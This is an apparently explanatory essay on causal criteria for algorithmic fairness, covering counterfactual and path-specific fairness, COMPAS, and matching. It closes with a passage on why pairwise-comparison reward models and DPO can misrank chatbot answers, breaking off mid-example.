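Under the other criterion, every influence of group is suspect unless we can justify it. A resolving variable is one that group affects in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows leads from group to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. The idea comes from a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to competitive ones. If we treat department choice as a resolving variable, Maria's rating still shows unresolved discrimination through the essay mark and the maths courses, but none of the 12 points she loses through her department count, not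 even the 8 that result from her schooling.

Path-specific fairness can separate those 8 points from the other 4, because it classifies whole paths instead of variables. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had her group been different along the unfair paths only. Suppose the only path we accept as fair is the one through women's own preferences among departments. We then change Maria's essay mark to 70 and her maths courses to five, but keep the extra applicant per place that comes from her preference as a woman. This gives 8 + 1 − 5 = 4 applicants per place and a rating of 79. The method corrects the affected features in this way instead of discarding them, so the university can still use what they show about Maria's ability.

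Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness objects to every effect of group. Formally, for a person with features x and group a, and for every other group a′ and possible result r, it requires

P(R with A set to a is r | X = x, A = a) = P(R with A set to a′ is r | X = x, A = a).

Both sides of the comparison concern the same person, with the same background factors. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* notes that path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness if we include every causal path.

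| Criterion | Judgement about the example | Part of the gap that counts |
|---|---|---|
| No proxy discrimination | The name is a proxy | 6 |
| No unresolved discrimination | Department choice is resolving | 16 |
| Path-specific fairness | Only women's own preferences among departments are acceptable | 24 |
| Counterfactual fairness | No effect of sex is acceptable | 28 |

Counterfactual fairness also protects individuals in a way that criteria based on averages do not. Kusner and colleagues point out that a rating could strongly favour half of a group's members because of their membership and strongly penalise the other half. The average rating could then be the same whichever group an intervention assigned everyone to, even though each person's own rating would depend heavily on group.

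Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that causal modelling adds little, because a counterfactually fair algorithm always satisfies demographic parity, which requires only that both groups get the same distribution of decisions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. The equivalence fails in the world where an applicant's town affects both her religion and her schooling. Changing her religion there would never change her result, yet the university accepts 60% of one religious group and 30% of the other. The two criteria are much closer if nothing affects both group membership and the other features. Kusner and colleagues would probably question the example, because they think anything that causes membership of a protected group, such as a mother's race, should normally be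 protected too.

### What we have to know besides the data

All four criteria need at least part of a causal graph, and most need a judgement about which influences are acceptable. They differ in how much more they require.

To remove proxy discrimination from Maria's rating, we have to know how much a woman's name lowers an essay mark. We can't find this by comparing the marks of essays with men's and women's names, because sex might also affect marks in other ways. An experiment can isolate the effect. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

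We can check for unresolved discrimination by tracing paths in the graph, without knowing the size of any effect. Removing it is harder. If we add 6 points to women's essays and adjust for the missing maths courses, the paths remain but their effects cancel. Kilbertus and colleagues accept this kind of cancellation and show that it generally requires the formula to use the person's group directly.

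Path-specific fairness also requires us to know that no hidden factor distorts the comparison. Suppose an unrecorded factor, the quality of careers advice at Maria's school, affects both her choice of department and her chance of admission. Men and women who apply to the same department may then differ in the advice they received. Chiappa and Gillam explain that the effect along a path may not be identifiable in such a case, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it.

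Counterfactual fairness usually needs the most information, because we have to infer a particular person's background factors. Maria's counterfactual rating depends on equations that in practice we have to assume. Kusner and colleagues say that even experiments on every variable generally can't refute such equations, since infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. An easier way to satisfy the criterion is to use only features that group membership does not affect, but many problems have few or no such features.

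"Counterfactual Fairness" takes its main example from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, and predicts their first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. The paper assumes that race and sex affect all of these, so its fair models use neither the scores nor the earlier grades directly. One model assumes that a hidden variable, "knowledge", lies behind them. Another uses the part of each that race and sex do not predict. The typical error in predicted grades rose from 0.873 with all the data to 0.929 with the first model and 0.918 with the second. The paper also tests whether standard predictors are counterfactually fair, but does so by assuming that the knowledge model is true. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fair if the model is right. It gives no evidence that students would have had the grades the model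 assigns them if their race or sex had been different.

### Can we change only a person's sex?

US discrimination law often relies on a similar thought experiment. In a 2020 decision on sex discrimination, the Supreme Court said that its test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that neither sex nor race is one thing that we could change by itself.

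Hu and Kohler-Hausmann challenge modularity, the assumption that we can alter one arrow in a causal graph and leave everything else as it was. They compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Mass and accepting the Pope's authority are part of what makes somebody a Catholic, not effects of a separate property, so if all Catholics gave them up, the category would change. Similarly, they think the association of maths with men is part of what sex means in our society. Drawing an arrow from sex to maths courses treats that association as an effect of something that would stay the same without it.

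They also argue that discrimination is wrong because of this social meaning. Imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it differs from rejecting women because earlobes make no difference to how people live. If schools also steered people with attached earlobes away from maths, the rejections would be more serious. So the 6 points Maria loses for her name matter partly because of the other disadvantages women face, which are set aside as separate effects in the graph. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would rather diagram what makes up a social category, and then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

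The earlobe example shows that a causal effect isn't enough to make a decision discriminatory. But it doesn't show that the effect is undefined, since we could change the earlobes in an applicant's photograph and see what the officer does. The argument is a bigger problem for counterfactual fairness, which requires us to say what Maria's whole education would have been like if she were a man.

Kusner and colleagues answer that changing someone's race or sex is shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. In *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022) propose changing only how a particular decision-maker perceives a person at a particular time. For Maria's essay, we would ask what mark the examiners would have given if they had thought she was a man.

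This is a much clearer question, but the answer depends on the time we start from. Suppose a company's interviewers mark women down and its managers then hire strictly by interview score. If we start from the managers' decision and take the scores as given, we find no discrimination. If we start from the interview, we do find it, but fewer of the applicants' features are settled by then. That makes it harder to defend the assumption that people with the same earlier features differ systematically only in their perceived sex, and observational data can't verify this assumption. The approach also divides Maria's case into questions about different people. The examiners are responsible for 6 points, but to find the effects of her schooling we would have to study her teachers' decisions too.

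Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, try to treat race itself as a cause while accepting that it is socially constructed. They describe a bird that pecks at anything red. We can't change an object from red to blue without changing its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan, but this is no reason to deny that redness causes the pecking. Similarly, they treat race as a summary of more specific features and social relations, so changing a person's race means changing some of these. A researcher who uses this approach has to state which features make up race, so that others can dispute the choice.

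The comparison works well for the bird because every shade of red has the same effect on it, but the features that make up a social category can have very different effects. If changing Maria's sex means changing only the name on her essay, her rating rises by 6 points. If it also means changing how her school treated her, the rating rises by 24 points, and if it means changing her preferences as well, the rating rises by 28. Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing between such comparisons takes a moral judgement, which they can express in their model but cannot derive from it.

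## Whether causal criteria avoid the conflicts between statistical ones

The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues apply whenever two groups have different base rates and predictions are imperfect. Learning why the base rates differ doesn't make them equal, so causal knowledge cannot refute the theorems. But it might help us choose between the conflicting criteria, or give us replacements that protect people just as well without conflicting.

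Causal reasoning can also lead to the same conflict. *The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness* (Saravanakumar, 2020) describes how group, outcome and score would have to be connected for the score to satisfy each of three statistical criteria. If group affects the score only through the outcome, the score satisfies equalized odds, because once we know whether somebody repaid a loan, knowing her group doesn't help us predict her score. If group is connected to the outcome only through the score, the score satisfies predictive parity. If group and score are unrelated influences on the outcome, the score satisfies demographic parity. Under each of these structures, the score fails the other two criteria. Saravanakumar concludes that the conflict comes from how the data arise rather than from a weakness in the model.

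Influences along different arrows can cancel, so these diagrams are a less secure proof than the arithmetic, which covers such cases. In Hardt and colleagues' second scenario, for example, the lender satisfies equalized odds by subtracting group from income, although group then affects the score directly.

### Choosing between criteria

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) uses knowledge of how the data arose to connect counterfactual fairness with tests of group fairness, which are less intuitive but easier to compute.

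*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) gives a procedure for choosing between the two criteria. Statistical parity is another name for demographic parity. Predictive parity requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups. No score can satisfy both criteria if the base rates differ. The paper's argument does not involve equal error rates, the other side of the COMPAS dispute.

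Causal criteria divide the gap between two groups into a direct effect of group membership, an indirect effect through mediators and a spurious part from confounders. US law lets an employer use some features that disadvantage a group if the job requires them, a principle known as business necessity. Somebody has to decide which parts of the gap count as business necessities. Those parts must be as large in the score as they are in the real outcome, and the rest must be zero in the score.

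Suppose the repayment rates of two groups differ by 20 percentage points, of which 12 come through income, 5 come from age differences that group membership did not cause, and 3 are a direct effect of group membership. If a court accepts only income as a business necessity, the groups' average scores must differ by 12 points. If it accepts none of the three sources, the gap must be 0, as statistical parity requires, and if it accepts all of them, the gap must be 20, as it is for a calibrated score. Plečko and Bareinboim say that practitioners face a spectrum of options instead of a "false dichotomy". They are right that intermediate options exist, but a score with a gap of 12 satisfies neither statistical parity nor calibration.

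Accepting every part of the gap doesn't guarantee predictive parity either, because the procedure compares only average effects. Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of the other repay, and the whole gap is direct. A lender who uses a lottery to approve 50% of the first group and 30% of the second reproduces the gap. But 50% of approved borrowers in the first group repay, compared with 30% in the second. To get predictive parity, the lender also needs a score that predicts repayment properly within each group.

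Plečko and Bareinboim apply the procedure to COMPAS. They treat age and sex as confounders, and a defendant's earlier offences and current charge as mediators. In their example, a court accepts only differences that come from age and sex. The table gives the gaps between non-white and white defendants in percentage points, with signs chosen so that the parts add up.

| Part of the gap | Actual reoffending | COMPAS predictions | Adjusted predictions |
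|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 | 6.00 | −0.72 |
| Through earlier offences and charge | 5.06 | 7.73 | 0.25 |
| From age and sex | 3.17 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| Total | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

COMPAS fails on the direct and indirect parts, which should both be zero. The adjusted predictions pass, since their remaining differences from the targets are within statistical error. COMPAS's failure is clearest in the direct effect of race, which is 6 points on its predictions but almost zero on recorded reoffending in this model.

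When Plečko and Bareinboim vary what the court accepts, the conflict between statistical parity and predictive parity reappears. Accepting nothing brings the predictions closest to statistical parity and furthest from predictive parity. Accepting both the confounders and the mediators does the opposite, and also makes the predictions more accurate. A court can use the procedure to carry out its decision about what is acceptable, but it must still make that decision itself.

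Turning the score into a yes-or-no decision involves a further choice. Suppose everyone in one group has a 55% chance of repaying, everyone in the other has a 45% chance, and the lender approves anybody above 50%. The 10-percentage-point gap in scores becomes a 100-point gap in approval rates. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes weak business necessity, which would justify only the original 10 points, from strong business necessity, which would also justify the 90 that the cut-off adds.

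Causal criteria depend on having the right causal graph. In the example of religion and university admission, acceptance rates differ by 30 points between the two groups. If the town where people grow up affects their religion, it is a confounder and the whole gap is spurious. If families choose a town because of their religion, the town is a mediator and the whole gap is indirect. A court that accepts indirect differences but not spurious ones would object to all 30 points in the first case and none in the second, even though the records could be identical.

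Even the Berkeley admissions data, the standard example in this field, don't determine which causal graph is correct. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) points out that later discussions of the case, including Pearl's, do not address the possibility of hidden common causes. For instance, if the women who applied to a department were better qualified on average than the men, equal acceptance rates within the department could hide discrimination against the women.

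### Comparing two worlds instead of two groups

Rahmattalabi and Xiang propose replacements for the conflicting criteria. They imagine two worlds that differ in how a decision-maker perceives people. In the first, everybody seems to belong to one group, and in the second, everybody seems to belong to the other. Causal equalized odds requires a prediction to have the same error rates in both worlds. Causal predictive parity requires the same share of positive predictions to be correct in both. The predicted outcome is itself somebody's decision, such as hiring or arresting a person.

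They prove that some predictor satisfies both criteria if the perceived group has zero average effect on the outcome, meaning that the share of people hired or arrested is the same in both worlds. They conclude that the causal criteria do not fundamentally conflict.

But the proof again uses Chouldechova's formula, applying it to each world separately. The premise of zero average effect gives both worlds the same base rate, which is what the statistical theorem requires of the groups. If the share of people hired or arrested differed between the worlds, the causal criteria would conflict as the statistical ones do.

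Rahmattalabi and Xiang are right that their premise differs from equal base rates in the observed data. If police would make the same arrests however they perceived people's race, the outcome would be the same in both worlds, even if one group had more arrests because of poverty or where its members live. The causal criteria can therefore be compatible when the statistical ones conflict.

This gain has a drawback, which we can see in the two groups of a thousand people from the discussion of COMPAS. Half of the first group reoffend, compared with 30% of the second. Suppose reoffending means a new arrest, perceived race has no effect on anybody's arrest, and the tool uses only facts that perceived race doesn't affect. Each imagined world then contains all 2,000 people with the same outcomes and the same flags.

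| | First group | Second group | Everybody perceived as first group | Everybody perceived as second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffend | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False negative rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | about 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The tool fully passes both causal tests, but people in the first group who never reoffend are still more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. Someone who objected to that gap has no reason to be satisfied. The causal criteria are compatible partly because they do not compare error rates between the two actual groups.

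The theorem is also weaker than it seems. It guarantees only that some predictor passes, and a predictor that flags people by tossing a coin is enough. Rahmattalabi and Xiang suggest that any predictor using only facts settled before the decision-maker perceives a person's group will pass. This requires the perceived group to have no effect at any combination of those facts, not just no effect on average.

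Suppose half of all applicants have a degree. If an employer perceives everybody as a man, it hires 60% of those with a degree and 40% of those without. If it perceives everybody as a woman, it hires 80% and 20%. It hires half of all applicants either way, so the average effect of perceived gender on hiring is zero. But if we predict that everyone with a degree will get the job, 60% of those predictions are right in the first case and 80% in the second.

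The premise fails in their data on police stops in New Orleans. They estimate that the arrest rate would be 8.2 percentage points lower if police perceived every driver as white instead of Black from the decision to search onwards. To correct for this, they estimate what would have happened to each driver if police had perceived everyone as white, and train a predictor on those outcomes. Its predicted arrest rates for Black and white drivers differ by 1.1 points, compared with 7.6 to 9.6 for three standard methods, and it is about as accurate.

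The same predictor has no gaps on the causal criteria, but the method guarantees this by making the outcomes in the two worlds equal before training, so the result isn't evidence that the estimated outcomes are right. In a simulation of biased hiring, the method again removes every causal gap, yet the share of correct positive predictions differs between men and women by 10.9 points, more than under any of the four alternatives. Rahmattalabi and Xiang reply that this figure uses the biased hiring decisions as its standard of correctness. That is a good reason to distrust the figure, but rejecting it for that reason means judging the predictor by outcomes nobody has observed.

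### Comparing only similar people

We can also keep both criteria by changing whom we compare. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, proposes matching, which researchers use to make observational data resemble an experiment. We pair members of the two groups who are alike in other relevant respects and test the score only on these pairs.

Suppose 60% of people with earlier convictions reoffend, compared with 20% of people without, and race makes no further difference. In the first racial group, 750 of 1,000 people have earlier convictions, and in the second, 250 of 1,000 do. The base rates of reoffending are then 50% and 30%, as before. A tool flags everyone with an earlier conviction. To match the groups on earlier convictions, we keep 250 people with convictions and 250 without from each group.

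| | First group, everyone | Second group, everyone | Either group, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| False negative rate | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The conflict disappears because matching has made the base rates equal. If race were still related to reoffending among people with the same record, the matched groups would have different base rates and the theorem would apply to them too. Matching also leaves out 500 people from each group. Most of the people with convictions in the first group have no counterpart in the second, so the matched comparison doesn't measure how many of them the tool flags wrongly.

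Matching people on earlier convictions might be the right comparison if we only want to know whether the tool treats similar people alike, but it is a poor one if those convictions result from discrimination. If police search one group more often and so catch more of its offences, matching on convictions treats the effects of those searches as a legitimate difference between the groups.

Honenberger, Ola and colleagues tried this on COMPAS records in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (2024). For two types of charge, they sorted defendants by sex, age bracket and number of earlier offences (none, one or several). They then added or removed records until both groups had the same numbers in each category. They measured the violation of equalized odds by adding the gap between the groups' true positive rates to the gap between their false positive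 rates.

| Defendants | Equalized-odds gap | Gap in positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Theft charges, unmatched | 0.296 | 0.035 |
| Theft charges, matched by adding records | 0.171 | 0.040 |
| Battery charges, unmatched | 0.358 | 0.082 |
| Battery charges, matched by adding records | 0.287 | 0.080 |
| Battery charges, matched by removing records | 0.245 | 0.045 |

Matching brings the two measures closer together but leaves substantial gaps. Black defendants still had higher false positive rates in every dataset. Honenberger and colleagues say this strengthens the case that COMPAS is unfair by the standard of error rates, but they warn that unrecorded differences such as income could explain these gaps. The matching categories are also coarse, so a defendant with two earlier offences counts as a match for one with twenty.

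They also built two datasets by drawing random matched pairs from all the charges. One has an equalized-odds gap of 0.140, compared with 0.423 for the full data, which looks like the best result for matching. But they had to reuse some records up to seven times, and the dataset has far more young defendants and fewer with several earlier offences than the original. They advise against using either dataset.

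Causal criteria can also create conflicts of their own. In his doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), Beigang proves that under certain conditions counterfactual fairness is incompatible with both equalized odds and predictive parity. For example, if nothing affects both group membership and the other features, changing everybody's group would give the first group the distribution of scores that the second group actually has. A counterfactually fair score must be unaffected by that change, so it has the same distribution in both groups, which is demographic parity. When base rates are unequal, demographic parity conflicts with predictive parity and, if the score is informative, with equalized odds.

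### Policies that nobody would choose

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) examine how causal criteria affect the people they are supposed to help. They imagine a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants and sees each applicant's race and test score. Everyone with a say in its policy wants more graduates, but they differ in how much weight they give to admitting more students from an underrepresented group, from none to a great deal.

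They prove that for almost every possible distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies any of several causal criteria, there is another policy the college could adopt that all these people would prefer. The criteria include path-specific fairness, counterfactual fairness and counterfactual equalized odds. The last requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.

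Their argument for counterfactual equalized odds runs as follows.

1. Any policy that these people could not all improve on admits the applicants with the best prospects in each group, down to a cut-off that may differ between groups.
2. Equal admission rates among applicants who would not graduate link the groups' cut-offs, so choosing one determines the others.
3. The number of places then determines the remaining cut-off, which leaves at most one candidate policy.
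4. That policy must also produce equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate. Nothing is left to adjust, so this happens only by coincidence.

This argument doesn't depend on the criterion being causal. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that the ordinary version of equalized odds has the same defect, so causal knowledge neither creates the problem nor solves it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) also argues that both tests based on error rates and tests that limit the influence of group membership have deep statistical limitations.

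Counterfactual fairness can require a college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their race or test score, as it does in a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants. This is because the chance of the applicant most likely to be admitted must equal the average chance of the people she might have been if her race had been different. If she might have had any test score, that average covers everybody in the other group. None of them has a higher chance than she does, so the average can equal hers only if they all have the same chance as her. The same reasoning extends this to every applicant.

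A small example shows the lottery's disadvantage. Suppose 100 people apply for 40 places. Strong applicants have an 80% chance of graduating and weaker ones a 40% chance.

| | Strong applicants | Weaker applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 30 | 30 |
| Underrepresented group | 10 | 30 |

On average, a lottery admits 16 students from the underrepresented group and produces 22.4 graduates. The college could instead admit 18 students from that group (all 10 of its strong applicants and 8 of its weaker ones) and 22 strong applicants from the majority. It could then expect 28.8 graduates, so anyone who values either goal would prefer this policy.

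The lottery result depends on how a change of race would affect test scores. If it would shift every score by the same amount, the college could use cut-offs that differ by that amount. In the equations for Maria's university rating, being a woman lowers every applicant's rating by 28 points, so the university can add 28 points back to women's ratings. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare, which is plausible, since schools don't affect all their pupils in the same way. Adding a feature that race doesn't affect, such as age, helps little, because a counterfactually fair policy could use age but would still have to ignore test scores.

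The more general result depends on whose preferences count. The people in the theorem agree about which applicants are worth admitting at all and how to rank applicants within each group, and disagree only about how much weight to give diversity. They do not include anyone who thinks the college wrongs applicants by letting race affect their chances, whatever the effect on graduation. Such a person may know that another policy would produce more graduates and more diversity and still reject it, just as someone can support a right to a fair trial without believing that it always leads to more accurate verdicts.

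Nilforoshan and colleagues would prefer colleges to choose policies by their expected consequences. This also requires causal knowledge, but about what happens to students if the college admits them rather than what their lives would have been like if they belonged to another race. Experiments can help measure the effects of admission. The college would still have to decide how many graduates an increase in diversity is worth.

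### Why a longer list of tests doesn't help

Combining many criteria to make up for the defects of each cannot establish that two groups are alike, as Smola and Smola's theorem about finite lists of tests shows. Each test compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. Suppose half of one group earn 2 and half earn 4, while half of the other earn 1 and half earn 5. Average income is 3 in both groups, but the average squared income is 10 in the first and 13 in the second. We could add a test for squares, but other groups would pass both tests and still differ.

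Smola and Smola generalize this by treating the difference between the groups as an arrow in an infinite-dimensional space. Each test measures the arrow's length in one direction. Passing a finite number of tests shows that the arrow has no length in those directions, but it can still have length in others. The theorem holds even when base rates are equal, so it covers cases where the familiar criteria do not conflict.

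Testing is still useful. A carefully chosen list of tests leaves less room for differences as it grows, and on COMPAS data the remaining difference was too small to measure after the two best tests. A finite list can also be enough if we care only about a limited class of differences, such as differences in the averages of ten particular features and their weighted sums.

Smola and Smola say that causal criteria lie outside their framework, so their theorem is not an objection to such criteria. But the mathematics applies to any two distributions that differ. If we compared two imagined worlds, as Rahmattalabi and Xiang do, a finite list of averages could also miss a difference between them. Counterfactual fairness avoids this by setting a condition for every combination of features, which is why it is so hard to verify.

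### Better predictions

Perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the statistical theorem, so we can also reduce the conflict by learning more about individuals, without any causal assumptions. To calculate by how much, suppose a score is calibrated in a group with base rate p, and let r be the share of the variation in outcomes that the score explains. Then r is 0 if everyone gets the base rate as their score and 1 if the score predicts perfectly.

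Among people with score s, a fraction s reoffend. The average score of reoffenders is therefore the average of s² divided by p, which works out at p + r(1 − p). The average score of people who do not reoffend is p(1 − r). If r is the same in two groups with base rates p₁ and p₂, both averages differ between the groups by

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − r).

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the gap shrinks steadily as the score improves.

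| Share of variation explained | Average score of non-reoffenders, first group | Average score of non-reoffenders, second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

We can raise r by refining a calibrated score. If half the people with a score of 0.5 turn out to have a 30% chance of reoffending and the other half a 70% chance, we can give them scores of 0.3 and 0.7. The score stays calibrated and explains more of the variation.

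Refining the score for only one group can narrow one gap and widen another. If r rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first group and stays at 0.2 in the second, the gap among non-reoffenders falls from 0.16 to 0.01, but the gap among reoffenders rises from 0.16 to 0.31. This matters because developers often have more data about one group than another. Adding features can also make a score less reliable, because a model with many features and few records may fit chance patterns in its training data, so that its scores are no longer calibrated for new people.

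Better predictions do not reconcile equal error rates with demographic parity. If 50% of one group and 30% of another reoffend, a perfect predictor makes no errors in either group but flags them at those different rates. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, the more informative a score is about outcomes, the further it must depart from at least one of these two criteria.

A developer can improve r only so much, because whether people reoffend also depends on what happens after a court assesses them. And if the data record new arrests, and police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a better predictor is partly a better predictor of what the police will do.

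## What pairwise comparisons leave out of an AI training objective

Developers fit reward models to predict which of two answers a person will choose, then train chatbots as if the resulting scores measured how good the answers are. These scores can predict choices accurately and still be a poor measure of quality, just as risk scores trained on arrest records can predict arrests accurately and still be a poor measure of who commits crimes.

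### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model connects choices to scores. It assumes that every answer to a prompt has a score r, and that a person comparing answers 1 and 2 chooses answer 2 with probability

P(2 preferred to 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₂ − r₁))).

If p is the share of comparisons that answer 2 wins, we can turn this around to get the difference between the scores:

r₂ − r₁ = ln(p/(1 − p)).

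| Share choosing answer 2 | Score difference |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to every answer's score changes no prediction. Developers rarely have enough comparisons of one pair to calculate a share directly, so they adjust the reward model until it makes the choices in the whole dataset as probable as possible, and rely on it to score similar answers similarly. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and uses the same formula to fit the chatbot's own answer probabilities to the comparisons.

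A large difference between two answers' scores means that people very reliably choose one over the other. This reliability can differ from how much better the chosen answer is, even when only one person is choosing.

### One evaluator and many prompts

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes a developer choosing between two models. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer. Model B leaves the error in place but writes slightly better answers to two other prompts. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better if the developer values the correction at 100 and each improvement in style at 0.2.

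A four-step proof shows that no training method that uses only labels of which answer is better can always select the model the developer most prefers, however many labels it uses.

1. Suppose training can produce only two models, which differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which answer to each prompt is better. One cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1 overall. The other cares more about the second and prefers model 2.
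3. Both developers label every comparison the same way, so the training method gets the same data from each and has to select the same model.
4. Whichever model it selects, one of the developers prefers the other.

The theorem depends on training being able to produce only some models. If training could produce a model that gave the best answer to every prompt, the labels would be enough to identify it. In practice, developers keep the model close to its starting point, and improving some answers can make others worse. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons through a training run, the model fit 27 of them worse at the end than at the start.

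The missing information has the same form as in Sen's framework, with prompts in place of people, although Whitfill and Slocum say they are not aggregating people's preferences, because only the developer's preference counts. They show that if the developer's preferences between models are consistent, those preferences determine the value of each answer up to a common multiplier and a separate constant for each prompt, which is unit comparability. The labels give only an ordinal ranking of the answers to each prompt, with no comparability between prompts.

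The theorem assumes that the developer always labels the better answer correctly. If she makes more mistakes when two answers are close in value, her mistakes contain information about the size of the difference, and the Bradley–Terry model might recover it. Whitfill and Slocum doubt this. Almost everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so both comparisons produce about the same score difference. How often people choose an answer shows how easy it is to see that it is better, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters.

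They also object that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair. This objection is less serious, because a reward model can combine evidence from similar pairs. But that would only give a better estimate of how reliably people choose, so the first objection would remain. Their solution is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer.

### Many people and one pair of answers

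Now suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right for each individual. Everybody's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses x over y with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where β measures how closely choices follow utilities. With β = 5, somebody who gains 1.0 from x chooses it 99.3% of the time, and somebody who gains 0.1 chooses it 62% of the time. Using the same β for everyone already makes utilities comparable, because it treats equally reliable choices as evidence of equal gains. List needed a similar assumption about instrument readings. Even with this assumption, the comparisons can still point to the wrong answer.

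*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the US pay for college. The information matters a great deal to the few who need the grant.

Let x be an answer that mentions the grant and y one that doesn't. Suppose 15% of users prefer x by 1.0 and 85% prefer y by 0.1. On average, x is better by

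0.15 × 1.0 − 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.065.

But with β = 5, the share of comparisons that x wins is only

0.15 × 0.993 + 0.85 × 0.378 = 0.47,

so the reward model gives y the higher score. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it has only about four times as much effect on each comparison. It moves the chance of choosing x 49 percentage points away from 50%, while the majority's preference moves it 12 points. The logistic curve flattens out, so once a person is almost certain to choose an answer, caring about it even more makes hardly any difference.

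Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this. Suppose everybody in another population prefers y by 0.024. There too, x wins 47% of comparisons.

| | Mixed population | Unanimous population |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 15% prefer x by 1.0, 85% prefer y by 0.1 | Everybody prefers y by 0.024 |
| Average utility | x is better by 0.065 | y is better by 0.024 |
| Comparisons won by x | 47% | 47% |
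| People who choose x twice if asked twice | 27% | 22% |

If each person makes one anonymous comparison, the two populations produce the same data, so a developer cannot tell from it which answer has the higher average utility. The last row shows what asking each person a second question could add. That row assumes that people answer independently each time, which is unlikely if they remember their first answer, but a developer could ask about a different pair instead.

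Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons cannot always identify the ranking by average utility when people choose without error. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this to every continuous relationship between utility and the chance of choosing an answer. In one of its proofs, a population is diluted. We multiply everybody's utilities by 1,000, then replace all but one in a thousand people with people who don't care which answer they get. Average utilities stay the same, but at least 99.9% of choices become coin tosses. With enough dilution, no fixed number of comparisons can distinguish a population that favours x on average from one that favours y. Unlike the example of the two populations, this proof needs utilities to have no upper limit.

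According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, training on comparisons can still rank answers by average utility. It does so if people's deviations from the average are independent between answers and follow the same distribution for each answer, so that disagreement behaves like random noise. Some unusual distributions are exceptions. The grant example doesn't meet these conditions because people disagree much more about x than about y.

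### Why the training resembles a Borda count

With more than two answers, the scores also depend on which other answers people see. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by the share of comparisons they win. This is a form of the Borda count that uses wins instead of points.

The reason lies in how developers fit the scores. At the best fit, a small change in an answer's score cannot make the recorded choices more probable. For each answer a, this requires

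Σ 1/(1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b))) = Σ p(a, b),

where both sums run over all answers b, and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons with b that a wins. We can count a's comparison with itself as half a win on both sides. The left side is the number of wins the scores predict, and the right side is the actual number. Since the left side is the same increasing function of r_a for every answer, an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

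An example from Shirali and colleagues shows the consequence. Two groups of equal size evaluate three answers, β is 1, and utilities can exceed 1.

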